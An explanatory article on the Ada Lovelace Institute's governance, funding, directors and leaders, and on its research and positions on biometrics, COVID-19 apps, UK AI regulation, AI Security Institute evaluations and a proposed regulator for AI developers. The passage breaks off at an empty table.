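# Directors, board and policy positions of the Ada Lovelace Institute

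## What is the Ada Lovelace Institute, and who oversees it?

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a research institute in London that studies how data and artificial intelligence affect people and society. Its staff publish research, advise governments and regulators, and run surveys and citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, created the institute in 2018 and remains its main funder. The institute is named after Ada Lovelace, a nineteenth-century mathematician whom many people consider one of the first computer scientists.

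The institute can only produce evidence and argue from it; it cannot regulate or fine anyone. How far ministers, companies and the public trust that evidence depends partly on who funds the work and who appoints the institute's leaders. The Nuffield Foundation's *2025 Annual report and financial statements* (2026) summarises the four objectives of the institute's current three-year strategy: to explore what "AI in the public interest" could mean, study AI where it most affects people (above all in public services), examine the incentives for managing AI risks, and look at ways of redistributing power and opportunity.

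Several UK policy terms recur in the institute's work. A foundation model, such as the kind behind chatbots, is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or what harm it could cause. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the government body that evaluates the most advanced models. It is separate from the Ada Lovelace Institute and gained a vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The UK still has no general AI law. Governments have followed a sector-based approach, which leaves existing regulators to oversee AI in their own fields.

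### Why Nuffield created it

The Nuffield Foundation announced the institute in March 2018, after six months of talks with other organisations about the lack of agreed ethical frameworks and codes of practice for new technologies. That month, the press was reporting widely on the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's alleged use of Facebook data, and a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time. Dame Colette Bowe, a Nuffield trustee, cited both cases to argue that the public tends to examine such technologies only after something has gone wrong. She wanted the institute and its partners to discuss them "before a critical incident".

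The idea had been around for a while. The Royal Statistical Society had published a *Data Manifesto*, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had reported on the "big data dilemma" in 2016, and the Royal Society and the British Academy had jointly called for better stewardship of data in 2017. Nuffield also had its own model in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which it had set up in 1991. The council had influenced policy and regulation in biology and medicine, and the new institute was to attempt something similar for data and algorithms. The government was setting up its own advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, at about the same time. Nuffield meant the institute to complement that centre and the regulators by taking a longer view.

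Eight partners helped found the institute: the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI; the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academies for the sciences and for the humanities and social sciences; the Royal Statistical Society; the Wellcome Trust, a large funder of health research; the Nuffield Council on Bioethics; techUK, the trade association for technology companies; and an initiative of Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder. The initiative later became a separate organisation, Luminate. The technology industry took part in the founding through techUK, whose deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, welcomed the institute and said that digital ethics is "not a substitute for regulation, but an essential complement".

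### How it is paid for

The Nuffield Foundation provided the institute's initial funding, committing £5 million over five years. Looking back over its 2018–2022 strategy, the Nuffield Foundation (2022) said it had committed more than £25 million in total to strategic projects, which included the creation of the institute, the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory and six large research grants.

The institute spent £2.9 million in 2025, nearly three times the yearly average of the founding commitment before allowing for inflation. That was a little over 9 per cent of the £30.8 million the Nuffield Foundation spent on its charitable work. The institute is the most expensive of the foundation's three centres, ahead of the Council on Bioethics (£2.0 million) and the Family Justice Observatory (£1.4 million). Nuffield shares the council's costs equally with the Wellcome Trust and the Medical Research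 Council.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our funders* lists additional funding from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, which distributes public research funds, and from Luminate and the Health Foundation. Third-party support for the institute and the Council on Bioethics rose in 2025, though the foundation's headline figures do not show how much of the £2.9 million was Nuffield's own money.

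Nuffield can afford this because it is funded by an endowment. Its investments were worth £596 million at the end of 2025, up £54 million in a year, and it is in the third year of a seven-year plan to spend more. The institute's funding therefore looks fairly safe for now, provided the trustees still want to continue it.

### How the oversight works

The Nuffield Foundation's eight trustees are legally responsible for the institute. They serve a first term of five years, which they and the foundation can agree to extend by up to four more. The Oversight Board ranks below the trustees and above the director, who leads the staff and speaks for the institute in public.

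The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Oversight Board*, a page for people thinking of applying, explains that the board is not a separate legal entity and answers to Nuffield's trustees. Its members have no fiduciary responsibilities, meaning that they do not have the legal duty of trustees to look after a charity's money and purposes. They oversee strategy, performance and remit, comment on the work plan, and act as "critical friends" to the director and senior staff. They also suggest research questions, advise on how to investigate them, and monitor whether the institute's income will last. Staff occasionally ask a member to help with a particular project.

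The board usually meets four or five times a year, for half a day each time, and the institute expects the whole commitment to take no more than six full days a year. Members serve three-year terms, renewable once, and receive an honorarium of £3,000 a year, which is £500 a day for a member who gives all six days.

The Nuffield Foundation appoints the chair, the board members and the director. It started with the chair in 2018. The foundation's announcement, *Sir Alan Wilson appointed Executive Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute*, says Wilson's first task was to lead an open recruitment for the rest of the board and for a director. It also says the board would "set the strategy and remit" of the institute. By 2025, applicants were told that the board would oversee the strategy and advise the director. The later description is of a weaker board, though some of the change is probably because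 the institute had no director or staff to advise in 2018.

The Nuffield Foundation has a single conflicts of interest policy for itself and all its centres. The current version, *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2026), distinguishes three kinds of conflict. A conflict is direct if a decision-maker stands to benefit personally, indirect if a close relative does, and perceived if nobody has money at stake but a reasonable onlooker might suspect undue interest. The test for a perceived conflict is whether the foundation would find it awkward to rebut the appearance of wrongdoing if a news story revealed the interest.

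In practice the procedure runs like this:

- On appointment, each board member completes an online declaration covering their own interests and, where relevant, those of partners, close relatives and business associates. They review it every year, and a manager at the foundation keeps a central register.
- Before a meeting, a member discloses any conflict with the business on the agenda, unless the register already shows it.
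- When the item comes up, the member leaves the room, unless the others expressly ask them to stay and give information. They do not count towards the quorum and have no vote.
- The minutes record the conflict, who had it, whether anyone withdrew and how the others reached the decision.
- If it is unclear whether an interest amounts to a conflict, the other members settle the point by majority vote.

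Interview panels must also consider conflicts of interest before appointing anyone. The policy rules out some candidates altogether, such as those whose main job requires them to advocate publicly for their employer's interests.

### The chairs

| Chair | Period | Position at appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Sir Alan Wilson (executive chair) | 2018 to February 2020 | Chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute |
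| Hetan Shah (interim) | February to June 2020 | Deputy chair of the institute's board |
| Dame Wendy Hall | June 2020 to October 2023 | Regius Professor of Computer Science, University of Southampton |
| Dame Julie Maxton | From October 2023, for a three-year term | Executive director of the Royal Society |

Wilson was the only executive chair, and held the post for what Nuffield planned as an 18-month development phase. The deputy chair filled in after Wilson retired, according to the University of Southampton's (2020) announcement that Hall would take over. Hall was appointed through open recruitment for a three-year term from 1 June 2020, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Professor Dame Wendy Hall appointed Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* (2020). She stayed a few months beyond that term.

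It is less clear who chairs the board today. The Nuffield Foundation's *Dame Julie Maxton appointed as Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* gives October 2026 as the end of her term. She was still chair in autumn 2025, when a welcome letter to applicants for board seats carried her name and that of the director, Gaia Marcus. No public source found by early December 2026 reports a renewal or a successor.

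Everyone on the list except Hall had close ties to one of the founding partners. Wilson ran the Alan Turing Institute. Shah joined the board while running the Royal Statistical Society. Maxton, at the Royal Society, had provided one of the supporting quotations for the 2018 launch, saying that the existing framework for governing data could not keep pace with the technology. Nuffield has tended to look for chairs among people it already knows, which has given the institute some very well-connected chairs but kept the post within a small part of British public life.

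### The board members

Nuffield appointed the first four members in December 2018. Computer Weekly pointed out that the news came soon after the government had named the board of its own Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, on 20 November. As the Nuffield Foundation's *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute* shows, it was a fairly academic group:

- Alix Dunn, a social entrepreneur who co-founded The Engine Room, a non-profit that works on technology and social change
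- Helen Margetts, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute who also directed the Alan Turing Institute's public policy programme
- Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher and co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk
- Hetan Shah, then executive director of the Royal Statistical Society

The board's second intake, in November 2019, had four members, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Four new board members appointed to Ada Lovelace Institute*: Francine Bennett, a data scientist and co-founder of Mastodon C, a data science firm; Rocio Concha Galguera, chief economist at the consumer organisation Which?; John Thornhill, innovation editor of the *Financial Times*; and Chris Todd, a chief superintendent at West Midlands Police who had set up a data science laboratory for the force. Bennett later served as interim director, and an undated British Library profile describes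 Bennett as a current board member after that period.

Three people later joined the board, two of them from large technology and consulting companies. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Centre for Technomoral Futures Director is new Ada Lovelace Institute Oversight Board* reported the appointment of Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who works on the ethics of data and AI. The other two were Ali Shah of the consulting firm Accenture and Shakir Mohamed of Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers of foundation models.

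The Ada Lovelace Institute most recently advertised for Oversight Board members in autumn 2025. Its *Oversight Board Members* (2025) invited applications by 29 October for up to four seats, from people with experience of strategic leadership, government or front-line services, technology, or academic research. A search found no public source that names anyone appointed.

### How independent is it?

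On its funders page, the institute describes itself as independent of government, academic institutions and the private sector. The list doesn't include the Nuffield Foundation, which is unsurprising because Nuffield's trustees provide most of the institute's money, choose its chair, board and director, and are legally responsible for it. If the trustees came to dislike the institute's direction, they could change its leaders or its budget, and on paper the Oversight Board could only object.

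On the other hand, having a single rich funder spares the institute much of the pressure other think tanks face. It does not have to sell research to technology companies or depend on government contracts to pay salaries. It is still not completely separate from government or industry. The Arts and Humanities Research Council's money is public, though it comes from a research funder rather than a minister. Nuffield had 72 per cent of its portfolio in global shares at the end of 2025, so it probably owns some stock in the companies the institute writes about. Most large endowments are in the same position, and this seems unlikely to influence the institute's research.

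A more realistic concern is that Nuffield may increasingly shape what the institute chooses to study. The Nuffield Foundation's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) presented its big in-house projects, including one on AI in education, as the start of closer collaboration with its centres. By the following year, the foundation and the institute had jointly published a review of AI in schools and sent a letter to the *Sunday Times*, and the institute was carrying out research with young people for Nuffield's programme on growing up. The foundation now says its centres work within the overall framework of its own strategic review. These developments suggest that the institute's agenda is closer to its funder's than it was, but they don't show that trustees interfere with findings.

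Two board members come from industry. One works for Google DeepMind, a company whose regulation the institute argues about, so critics could easily object to the appointment. But the institute needs people who know how companies build AI systems, and the board cannot order staff to write or drop anything. Two members among many, at a few half-day meetings a year, would struggle to change the institute's conclusions. Any influence they had would more likely be on the choice of topics, because board members comment on the work plan and suggest research questions.

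The conflict policy deals with some of this by barring board members from influencing the direction or content of research that relates to their other interests. The ban on people who must publicly defend their employer would exclude a company's lobbyist but leave one of its scientists eligible. Both rules seem sensible. The policy gives less guidance on how they apply to research, because all four of its worked examples concern grant applications, where it is easy to identify the decision and who gains from it. A discussion of which AI companies to study next year is much harder to divide into items that a member can leave the room for. Outsiders also have no easy way to check, because the policy opens the register of interests to staff, trustees and the centres' boards but makes no provision for publishing it.

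Ties to government have attracted less notice than ties to industry, but they are at least as strong. Wilson chaired the Home Office's science advisory council when Nuffield appointed him, and Margetts sat on it. Hall had co-chaired the government's 2017 review of AI and belonged to the AI Council, which advised ministers. Todd, a serving police officer, was on the board when the institute had just surveyed the public about facial recognition and was setting up a citizens' council on biometrics.

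## Who have its directors been, and what did each do?

The director influences the institute's daily work much more than the Oversight Board does. Three people have held the job: Carly Kind from July 2019 to February 2024, Francine Bennett as interim director until June 2024, and Gaia Marcus since then. Kind's and Bennett's terms overlap because Bennett was interim director while Kind was on maternity leave.

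### Carly Kind sets up the team

Kind is a human rights lawyer and a former legal director of Privacy International, a group that campaigns against state and corporate surveillance. By 2019 she was an independent consultant. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind appointed Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*, she was leading a European Commission-funded project on privacy regulation in Asia and Latin America, and advising UNICEF and the Council of Europe. She had also worked with technology companies on digital ethics.

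She started on 15 July 2019 with a brief to build an executive team, develop the Institute's research priorities and find partners. She considered making sure that people develop and govern AI ethically "the most pressing challenge to individual rights and societal values we face". She also hoped the technology might help with inequality, disease and climate change. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our Strategy 2019–2020* (2020) similarly described the Institute's core belief that society must share the benefits of data and AI fairly, and warned that technologies designed without regard to social justice would keep creating imbalances of power.

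By October 2021 the institute had 16 staff and had published 18 reports and briefings, according to its *Strategy 2021–24* (2021). The strategy also ruled out private-sector funding and consultancy work for companies, to avoid even the appearance of undue influence. The team concluded from its first three years that it had more effect when it intervened while a policy was still forming. The clearest example of this was in the spring of 2020.

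### The review of COVID-19 apps

During the first lockdown, the government and NHSX, the health service's technology unit, were planning a contact-tracing app. These apps record which phones have been near each other and alert people who may have caught the virus. The institute held a virtual meeting of experts on 7 April and published its rapid review, *Exit through the App Store?*, on 20 April.

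The review concluded that there was no evidence to support the immediate national rollout of contact-tracing apps, symptom trackers or digital immunity certificates. The difficulty with the apps was a mixture of technical limitations and doubts about how many people would install them. Immunity certificates had a more basic problem, which was that scientists did not yet understand immunity to the virus well enough to test for it. As the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Should the UK Government use technology to transition* (2020) sets out, the institute wanted three safeguards before any app went ahead:

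- a new Group of Advisors on Technology in Emergencies, which would have to approve the app
- an Act of Parliament limiting what the data could be used for, who could see it and for how long
- a guarantee that installing the app would be voluntary

Kind argued that an app for leaving lockdown would work only if many people used it, so releasing a bad one early could destroy the trust that a better one would need later. She did not oppose using technology for this purpose, but she wanted "cast-iron" sunset clauses requiring the government to dismantle any surveillance system when the emergency ended.

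It is hard to tell how much difference the review made. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exit through the App Store?* page lists its effects: an MP took it to the Commons Science and Technology Committee, a peer used it to support a question in the Lords, and an unofficial Whitehall source said that ministers' briefing notes referred to it. This suggests that people in government read it. Four organisations offered to form the advisory group, but the page lists no decision by ministers to create one. Kind later gave much of the credit for preventing more invasive apps to Google and Apple, whose decentralised system kept dozens of governments from building their own.

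The institute returned to the subject in 2023 with data on 34 countries. Biometric Update's *We will never know exactly how effective digital health passes were* reported that governments had introduced contact-tracing apps and vaccine passports without deciding what would count as evidence that they worked. The 2020 review had asked for that kind of check in advance, and without one, nobody could say afterwards whether the data collection had been worth it. The institute's *Answers in the App Store* (2023) turned the findings into advice for the next health emergency.

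### The Ryder Review

Biometric data are measurements of bodily traits such as a person's face, fingerprints, voice or walk. After the Commons Science and Technology Committee called for an independent review of how such data could be used and kept, the institute commissioned one in 2020 from Matthew Ryder QC, a barrister at Matrix Chambers. In *The Ryder Review*, Ryder (2022) found the law in England and Wales fragmented, confused and behind the technology, which had spread from policing to employers, schools and shops.

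Ryder made ten recommendations. One was to suspend public use of live facial recognition until there was a legally binding code, according to *UK urgently needs to regulate biometric technologies, warns review*, a report from the IET, the professional body for engineers. The institute published its own proposals the same day, based partly on the Citizens' Biometrics Council, a panel of 50 members of the public. The institute's *Urgent need for new laws governing biometric technologies* (2022) called for comprehensive legislation, an independent regulator, and tests of accuracy and proportionality before anyone used biometrics for high-stakes decisions.

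It also wanted an immediate moratorium in public services on "one-to-many" identification, which compares a person with a whole database to find out who they are, and on systems that sort people into categories. The moratorium would last until Parliament passed a new law. Fraser Sampson, then the government's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, and Baroness Hamwee, who chaired the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, both said in supplied statements that the existing arrangements needed to be clearer or stronger, but neither mentioned a moratorium.

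### What Kind thought AI ethics should be about

In *The term 'ethical AI' is finally starting to mean something* (VentureBeat, August 2020), Kind divided the field's history into three waves. Philosophers dominated the first, which produced 74 sets of ethical principles between 2016 and 2019, most of them too general to settle any real case. Computer scientists led the second and tried to fix bias with technical measures, such as building fairness requirements into models. Kind objected that this work addresses whether a system functions well but not whether anyone should use it. For example, a facial recognition system that is equally accurate for everyone may simply be a better tool for surveillance.

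The third wave, which she supported, was about power and justice, and it used courts, protests and bans as well as research. Her examples from 2020 included a Dutch court stopping a fraud-detection algorithm and British school leavers protesting against the algorithm that had lowered their exam grades. She also criticised her own institute for holding an "Ethics Panel to End All Ethics Panels" with no people of colour on it.

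Four months later, after Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, Kind took part of this back. In VentureBeat's *Ethics in AI* (2020), she called her earlier argument "overly simplistic" at best. She had treated researchers inside technology companies as co-opted and had overlooked how much they resisted from within. She was right to correct this. Even the August article had credited Gebru and Joy Buolamwini with pushing Amazon and IBM to pause sales of facial recognition, and their campaign relied on the kind of accuracy testing that Kind had placed in the second wave.

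### Kind in Australia

After directing the Ada Lovelace Institute, Carly Kind became the first person to serve as Australia's standalone privacy commissioner since the government restored the separate post. She was due to start on 26 February 2024, according to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2023). The Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind will step down as Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute* describes the job as "Australia's first Privacy Commissioner", which isn't quite right. Angelene Falk had held the title since 2018 alongside the post of information commissioner, and Timothy Pilgrim had been a dedicated privacy commissioner before that, according to iTnews' *Australia to reinstate standalone privacy commissioner*.

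Her best-known decisions there are about shops' use of facial recognition. In late 2024 she found that Bunnings, a hardware chain, had broken the Privacy Act by using it in more than 60 stores to look for violent customers and repeat thieves. In August 2025 she reached a similar finding about Kmart, which had scanned everyone who entered 28 stores to catch refund fraud. She thought Kmart's system had done little to stop fraud, and that scanning every shopper to find a few suspects was disproportionate. Kind wrote in *Is there a place for facial recognition in Australian society* that the two decisions did not amount to a ban. Australian law allows a company to collect biometric data without consent in some situations, such as when it is necessary to deal with serious threats or unlawful activity.

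Bunnings appealed and succeeded in part, winning on the main point. *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026) reports that the Administrative Review Tribunal set aside Kind's determination on 4 February 2026. The tribunal accepted that the chain faced serious violence and theft in stores that sell items such as axes and drills, and that it had kept the data secure and to a minimum. It agreed with Kind that Bunnings had failed to tell customers properly and had lacked adequate policies. It also left in place her finding that the Act applies even when a system holds a face for only milliseconds. Kind did not appeal. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she told retailers to treat the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light".

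Kmart's appeal is still open, with hearings due in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. On 3 December 2026 the OAIC (2026) announced that it had used its new powers to issue infringement and compliance notices for the first time.

In Britain, Kind had argued that old laws were inadequate for biometrics and that Parliament should write new ones. As a regulator she has to work with an Act from 1988, and she argues that its general principles can and must be applied to new technology. The Bunnings appeal shows the weakness of relying on them, because the commissioner and the tribunal applied the same proportionality test to the same stores and reached opposite conclusions.

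### Francine Bennett's interim period

Bennett, already a member of the board, had been an early Google employee and had later run data and AI teams at a drug discovery firm.

No public source gives the date Bennett took over. Nuffield was already calling her interim director when it announced the appointment of Maxton, who became chair in October 2023. Kind was on maternity leave when Australia announced her appointment that November, according to InnovationAus' *Govt appoints standalone privacy, FOI watchdogs*. Bennett therefore seems to have begun by covering the leave and stayed on when Kind left for good. She led the institute for at least eight months.

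As interim director, Bennett attended the government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and spoke for the institute on BBC radio and television. The 2021–24 strategy remained in force. In her statement on handing over, she praised the institute's "independent, evidence-based and collaborative approach" and suggested no change to it. She then returned to the board. Since October 2025 she has also been on the board of the British Library, where she chairs the committee on its digital portfolio.

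### Gaia Marcus and the 2025–28 strategy

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) announced Marcus's appointment on 2 April 2024, after an open recruitment, and she started in June. She has a master's degree in human rights but has spent most of her career getting organisations to use data well. At Centrepoint, a charity for homeless young people, she set up a national helpline and the UK's first open data source on youth homelessness. In government she was head of the National Data Strategy, and later held senior data posts at the Office for National Statistics and the department for local government. The institute had lobbied on the 2020 version of the National Data Strategy, so she already had experience of receiving its advice.

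Much of the institute's work in Marcus's first year concerned public services. It published *Learn Fast and Build Things*, a briefing on what it had learned from six years of studying AI in the public sector. In *Ada Lovelace Institute highlights issues for AI in public services*, the journalist Mark Say described the briefing as advice for governments that want to move faster. The institute followed it in May 2025 with four recommendations on the foundations for public-sector AI.

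The Ada Lovelace Institute published its *Strategy 2025-28* in September 2025. In her introduction, Marcus rejects three common stories about AI as incomplete: that an all-knowing AI companion is worth the surveillance it requires, that future catastrophe matters more than any present harm, and that AI is a clever novelty of little use. She accepts that AI capabilities could accelerate in an unprecedented way, within years or decades. She objects that large technology companies describe the future they want in great detail, while governments have no democratic vision of their own and rarely ask the public for one.

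The strategy is gloomier about politics than the previous one. It describes governments competing in an AI "arms race", a few companies controlling the chips, data and talent, and ministers hoping for economic growth reopening protections that Parliament has already agreed. On regulation, the institute argues that whoever is best placed to manage a risk should have the power and a real incentive to do so. It therefore plans to study investors, buyers and auditors as well as lawmakers.

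| | 2021–24 strategy | 2025–28 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of goals | Six | Four |
| Data | A goal of its own, on responsible stewardship | Part of the work on AI |
| Public services | One of five research programmes | The main focus of one goal |
| Power | Audits, impact assessments and independent oversight | Also dependence on a few companies, and economic alternatives to them |
| Measuring success | Specific signs of success for each goal | General types of impact only |

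The new goals in the last row are a step backwards because they are harder to check and, in the case of economic power, much more ambitious. In 2021 the institute said, for example, that it would have succeeded if public bodies adopted good practice in auditing algorithms, and an outsider could check that. The institute can study alternatives to the biggest technology companies, but it cannot build one.

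In a summary of her evidence to the Commons science committee, Marcus (2025) made a narrower argument, that people need to be specific about what they mean by "AI" because they use the success of narrow tools to justify spending on generative AI, which produces text and images. Better weather forecasts, for example, are little evidence of whether a chatbot will help a benefits office. She added that AI pilots do not fix old computer systems and poor data. The line between narrow and general tools has become less clear as general models take over specialised jobs, but she is still right that a department needs evidence about the particular use it is paying for.

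Marcus appears still to be in post. Her profile pages at the International Growth Centre and the Centre for Science and Policy listed her as director in August 2026, and searches up to early December found no public report that she has left.

### How much did the director matter?

The institute's mission has barely changed since 2019, and the six working principles in its current strategy are almost the same as those of 2021. Kind and Marcus both think AI cannot be judged apart from the people and institutions using it, and both worry about who holds power over it. The funder and the board would probably not have appointed anyone who disagreed.

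The institute's work has moved from biometrics, data rights and pandemic technology towards AI in public services and the power of large companies. The directors' careers may partly explain this, since Kind was a privacy lawyer and Marcus, who followed her, was a civil servant. Kind made facial recognition a large part of her next job, and Marcus's insistence on fixing old computer systems seems to come from having had to work with them.

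But the institute was already surveying the public about facial recognition within a few months of Kind's arrival, and her 2021 strategy included a study of how councils use predictive analytics and a possible programme on AI in schools. So Marcus was expanding work she had inherited. The pandemic had also ended, generative AI had reached the public, and governments had become keener on growth and less keen on regulation. Any director would have had to respond to these developments, which probably explain more of the shift than the change of director does.

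## What has it argued about AI regulation, the AI Security Institute and foundation models?

Under all three directors, the institute has argued that Parliament should give regulators legal powers over AI, because existing law leaves gaps and companies can abandon voluntary promises. In 2023 it mainly wanted ministers to strengthen Britain's current regulators, but by 2026 it went further and wanted a new one.

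### Testing the sector-based approach

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper with five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The government asked existing regulators to apply the principles, but gave them no new powers and, at first, no legal duty to follow them. The institute replied on 18 July with *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), for which it commissioned a legal analysis from AWO, a data rights firm. The report assessed three things: whether the government's approach covers all the places where people use AI, whether regulators can do the work, and whether the government is moving fast enough.

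The clearest problem was that large parts of the economy have no regulator, or only a partial one. In recruitment, for example, an employer's screening software might wrongly reject an applicant. The Information Commissioner can look into how the employer handled the applicant's data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can act if the software discriminated. But no regulator supervises recruitment as a whole, so nobody has the job of checking whether the software can pick good candidates. The applicant may never learn that software made the decision.

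To improve regulators' capability, the institute recommended giving them much more money, a common set of powers and a legal duty to take account of the principles. It also wanted ministers to consider an AI ombudsman to handle complaints. In February 2024 the government offered regulators £10 million to build their skills. The institute later said established safety regimes typically cost more than £100 million a year.

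The institute worried that foundation models were reaching the public well before the government planned to have rules ready. It proposed requiring developers to report key information about these models to the government. It also asked ministers to rethink a data bill that would have weakened people's protection against automated decisions. That bill lapsed at the 2024 election, but its successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, loosened the same rules.

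Most of the 18 recommendations kept the sector-based approach and were meant to make it work. *UK AI Regulations Criticized*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, called the proposals a "major overhaul", which seems too strong.

Ministers have defended that approach by arguing that regulators who understand their sectors should deal with AI at the point of use. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, quotes Baroness Lloyd of Effra making this case and accepts that the approach works well for some issues. A medicines regulator knows far more about diagnostic software than a general AI regulator would. But the approach doesn't help the job applicant, and it leaves nobody responsible for a foundation model that hundreds of products share.

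### Why evaluations cannot show that a product is safe

After the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the government relied heavily on AISI to evaluate models that companies made available voluntarily. For *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute studied how much this kind of testing can establish, reviewing the literature and interviewing people at model developers, testing companies, academic labs and civil society organisations. It concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot by themselves determine whether a product built on a foundation model is safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

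The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), a commentary that drew on the same research, gives three reasons:

- **Developers can game the tests.** A company can train a model on the questions it will face, or choose the tests it expects to pass. Existing tests are also poor at measuring effects on minority groups.
- **Models change.** A small change to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably or override its safety features. AISI might test one version of a model while the public uses another.
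- **Safety depends on use.** A drug regulator knows roughly who will take a medicine and why. Nobody knows this about a general-purpose model, and a test of the model can't show, for example, whether a benefits adviser would notice its mistakes.

Evaluation practice since 2024 mostly supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's position. In July 2026, AISI itself warned that results on cyber risk depend on how much computing power the tester pays for, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A cheap test can therefore make a model look less capable than it is.

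Testing a model just before release also comes too late for some risks. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing the model.

But the institute's comparison with medicines understates what evaluations can do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Some dangers also depend much less on the product than others. A model that can break into a well-defended computer network is worrying whichever app a company builds on it. Evaluations are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, and the institute's argument is strongest against treating a good result as proof of safety.

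In May 2026 the institute called for governments to define successful AI governance, agree on shared measures and support independent audits, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026). It also preferred continuous monitoring to one-off compliance checks, which makes sense if products keep changing after they pass a test.

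### From a stronger AISI to a new regulator

The institute's main complaint about AISI in 2024 was its lack of legal powers. *Safety first?* cites reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI early access to their latest models, despite promising to do so before Bletchley. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the Commons science committee also found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models. Companies that did cooperate usually let AISI prompt a model but not examine its training data.

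The institute wanted AISI to work with sector regulators on testing real products, perhaps starting with tools the government was piloting on its own staff. It also wanted Parliament to give AISI and the regulators powers to compel companies to hand over models, training data and documentation; to block the release of models or products that seemed too dangerous; and to remove unsafe products from the market. Companies might have to pay for this through fees or a levy, as drug companies and banks do.

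If evaluations cannot show that a model is safe, the regulator in this proposal needs other evidence to decide which models to approve. The institute proposes testing products where people use them. This could work well for a tool that summarises documents for civil servants, but it is much harder for a general chatbot, because people use it for almost everything and a trial could cover only a fraction of those uses.

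When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said the body would concentrate on serious security risks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute has always used the term "AI safety" more broadly, to include everyday failures and unfair treatment.

On 13 July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a report on the gap between testing and enforcement. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the report found that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has "world-class technical capacity" but still relies on companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action. AISI can therefore discover a risk without anyone having the power to prevent the harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated regulator for AI developers, with three powers.

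The regulator could compel access to models for testing. That power matters most when a company has something to hide or a commercial reason to hurry, because goodwill is least reliable then. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also note that AISI's early access to models has been under threat.

It could set conditions for public release, and in 2024 the institute gave further testing and specific safety mechanisms as examples. A condition that a developer cannot meet has the same effect as blocking the release, a power the institute also wanted that year.

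If someone identifies harm from a model that runs on a company's own computers, the regulator could order the company to change the model or switch it off. That would not work for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall the copies. For those models, the regulator would have to rely almost entirely on conditions on release.

The biggest change since 2024 is that a separate regulator would hold the powers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) might well prefer this. In October 2026 it said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers and wanted to help the industry agree on best practice. Companies may speak more openly to a body that cannot punish them. But they would probably become more guarded if AISI passed its findings straight to a regulator, and if it did not, the gap the Ada Lovelace Institute complains about would remain.

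### What happened to the AI bill

Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a new government's planned laws, said only that ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) welcomed this but asked for a bill early in the Parliament. Marcus called rules for the most advanced models "only the first step". She wanted a wider law that would cover sensitive uses of AI, such as live facial recognition by the police and AI in the workplace, and give people new ways to seek redress.

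Neither law followed. Liz Kendall, who became technology secretary in September 2025, rejected the idea of an all-encompassing AI bill. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025) reminded ministers of their manifesto and argued on the institute's behalf that AI should be "safe before sale", partly because people will not adopt technology they do not trust. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill.

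Parliament became more impatient that autumn. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers called in September for emergency powers, including a "kill switch" to shut down dangerous AI systems. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, found the law "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating regulation. The institute had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. The committee also objected that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, although those organisations are often less able to spot or prevent harm. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 recommendations in the report, including due diligence duties for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions.

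The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, focuses on the most advanced models. It lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, several of which match the powers the institute proposed in July.

| Power the institute wants | Position in late 2026 | Related gaps in *Guardrails for growth* |
|---|---|---|
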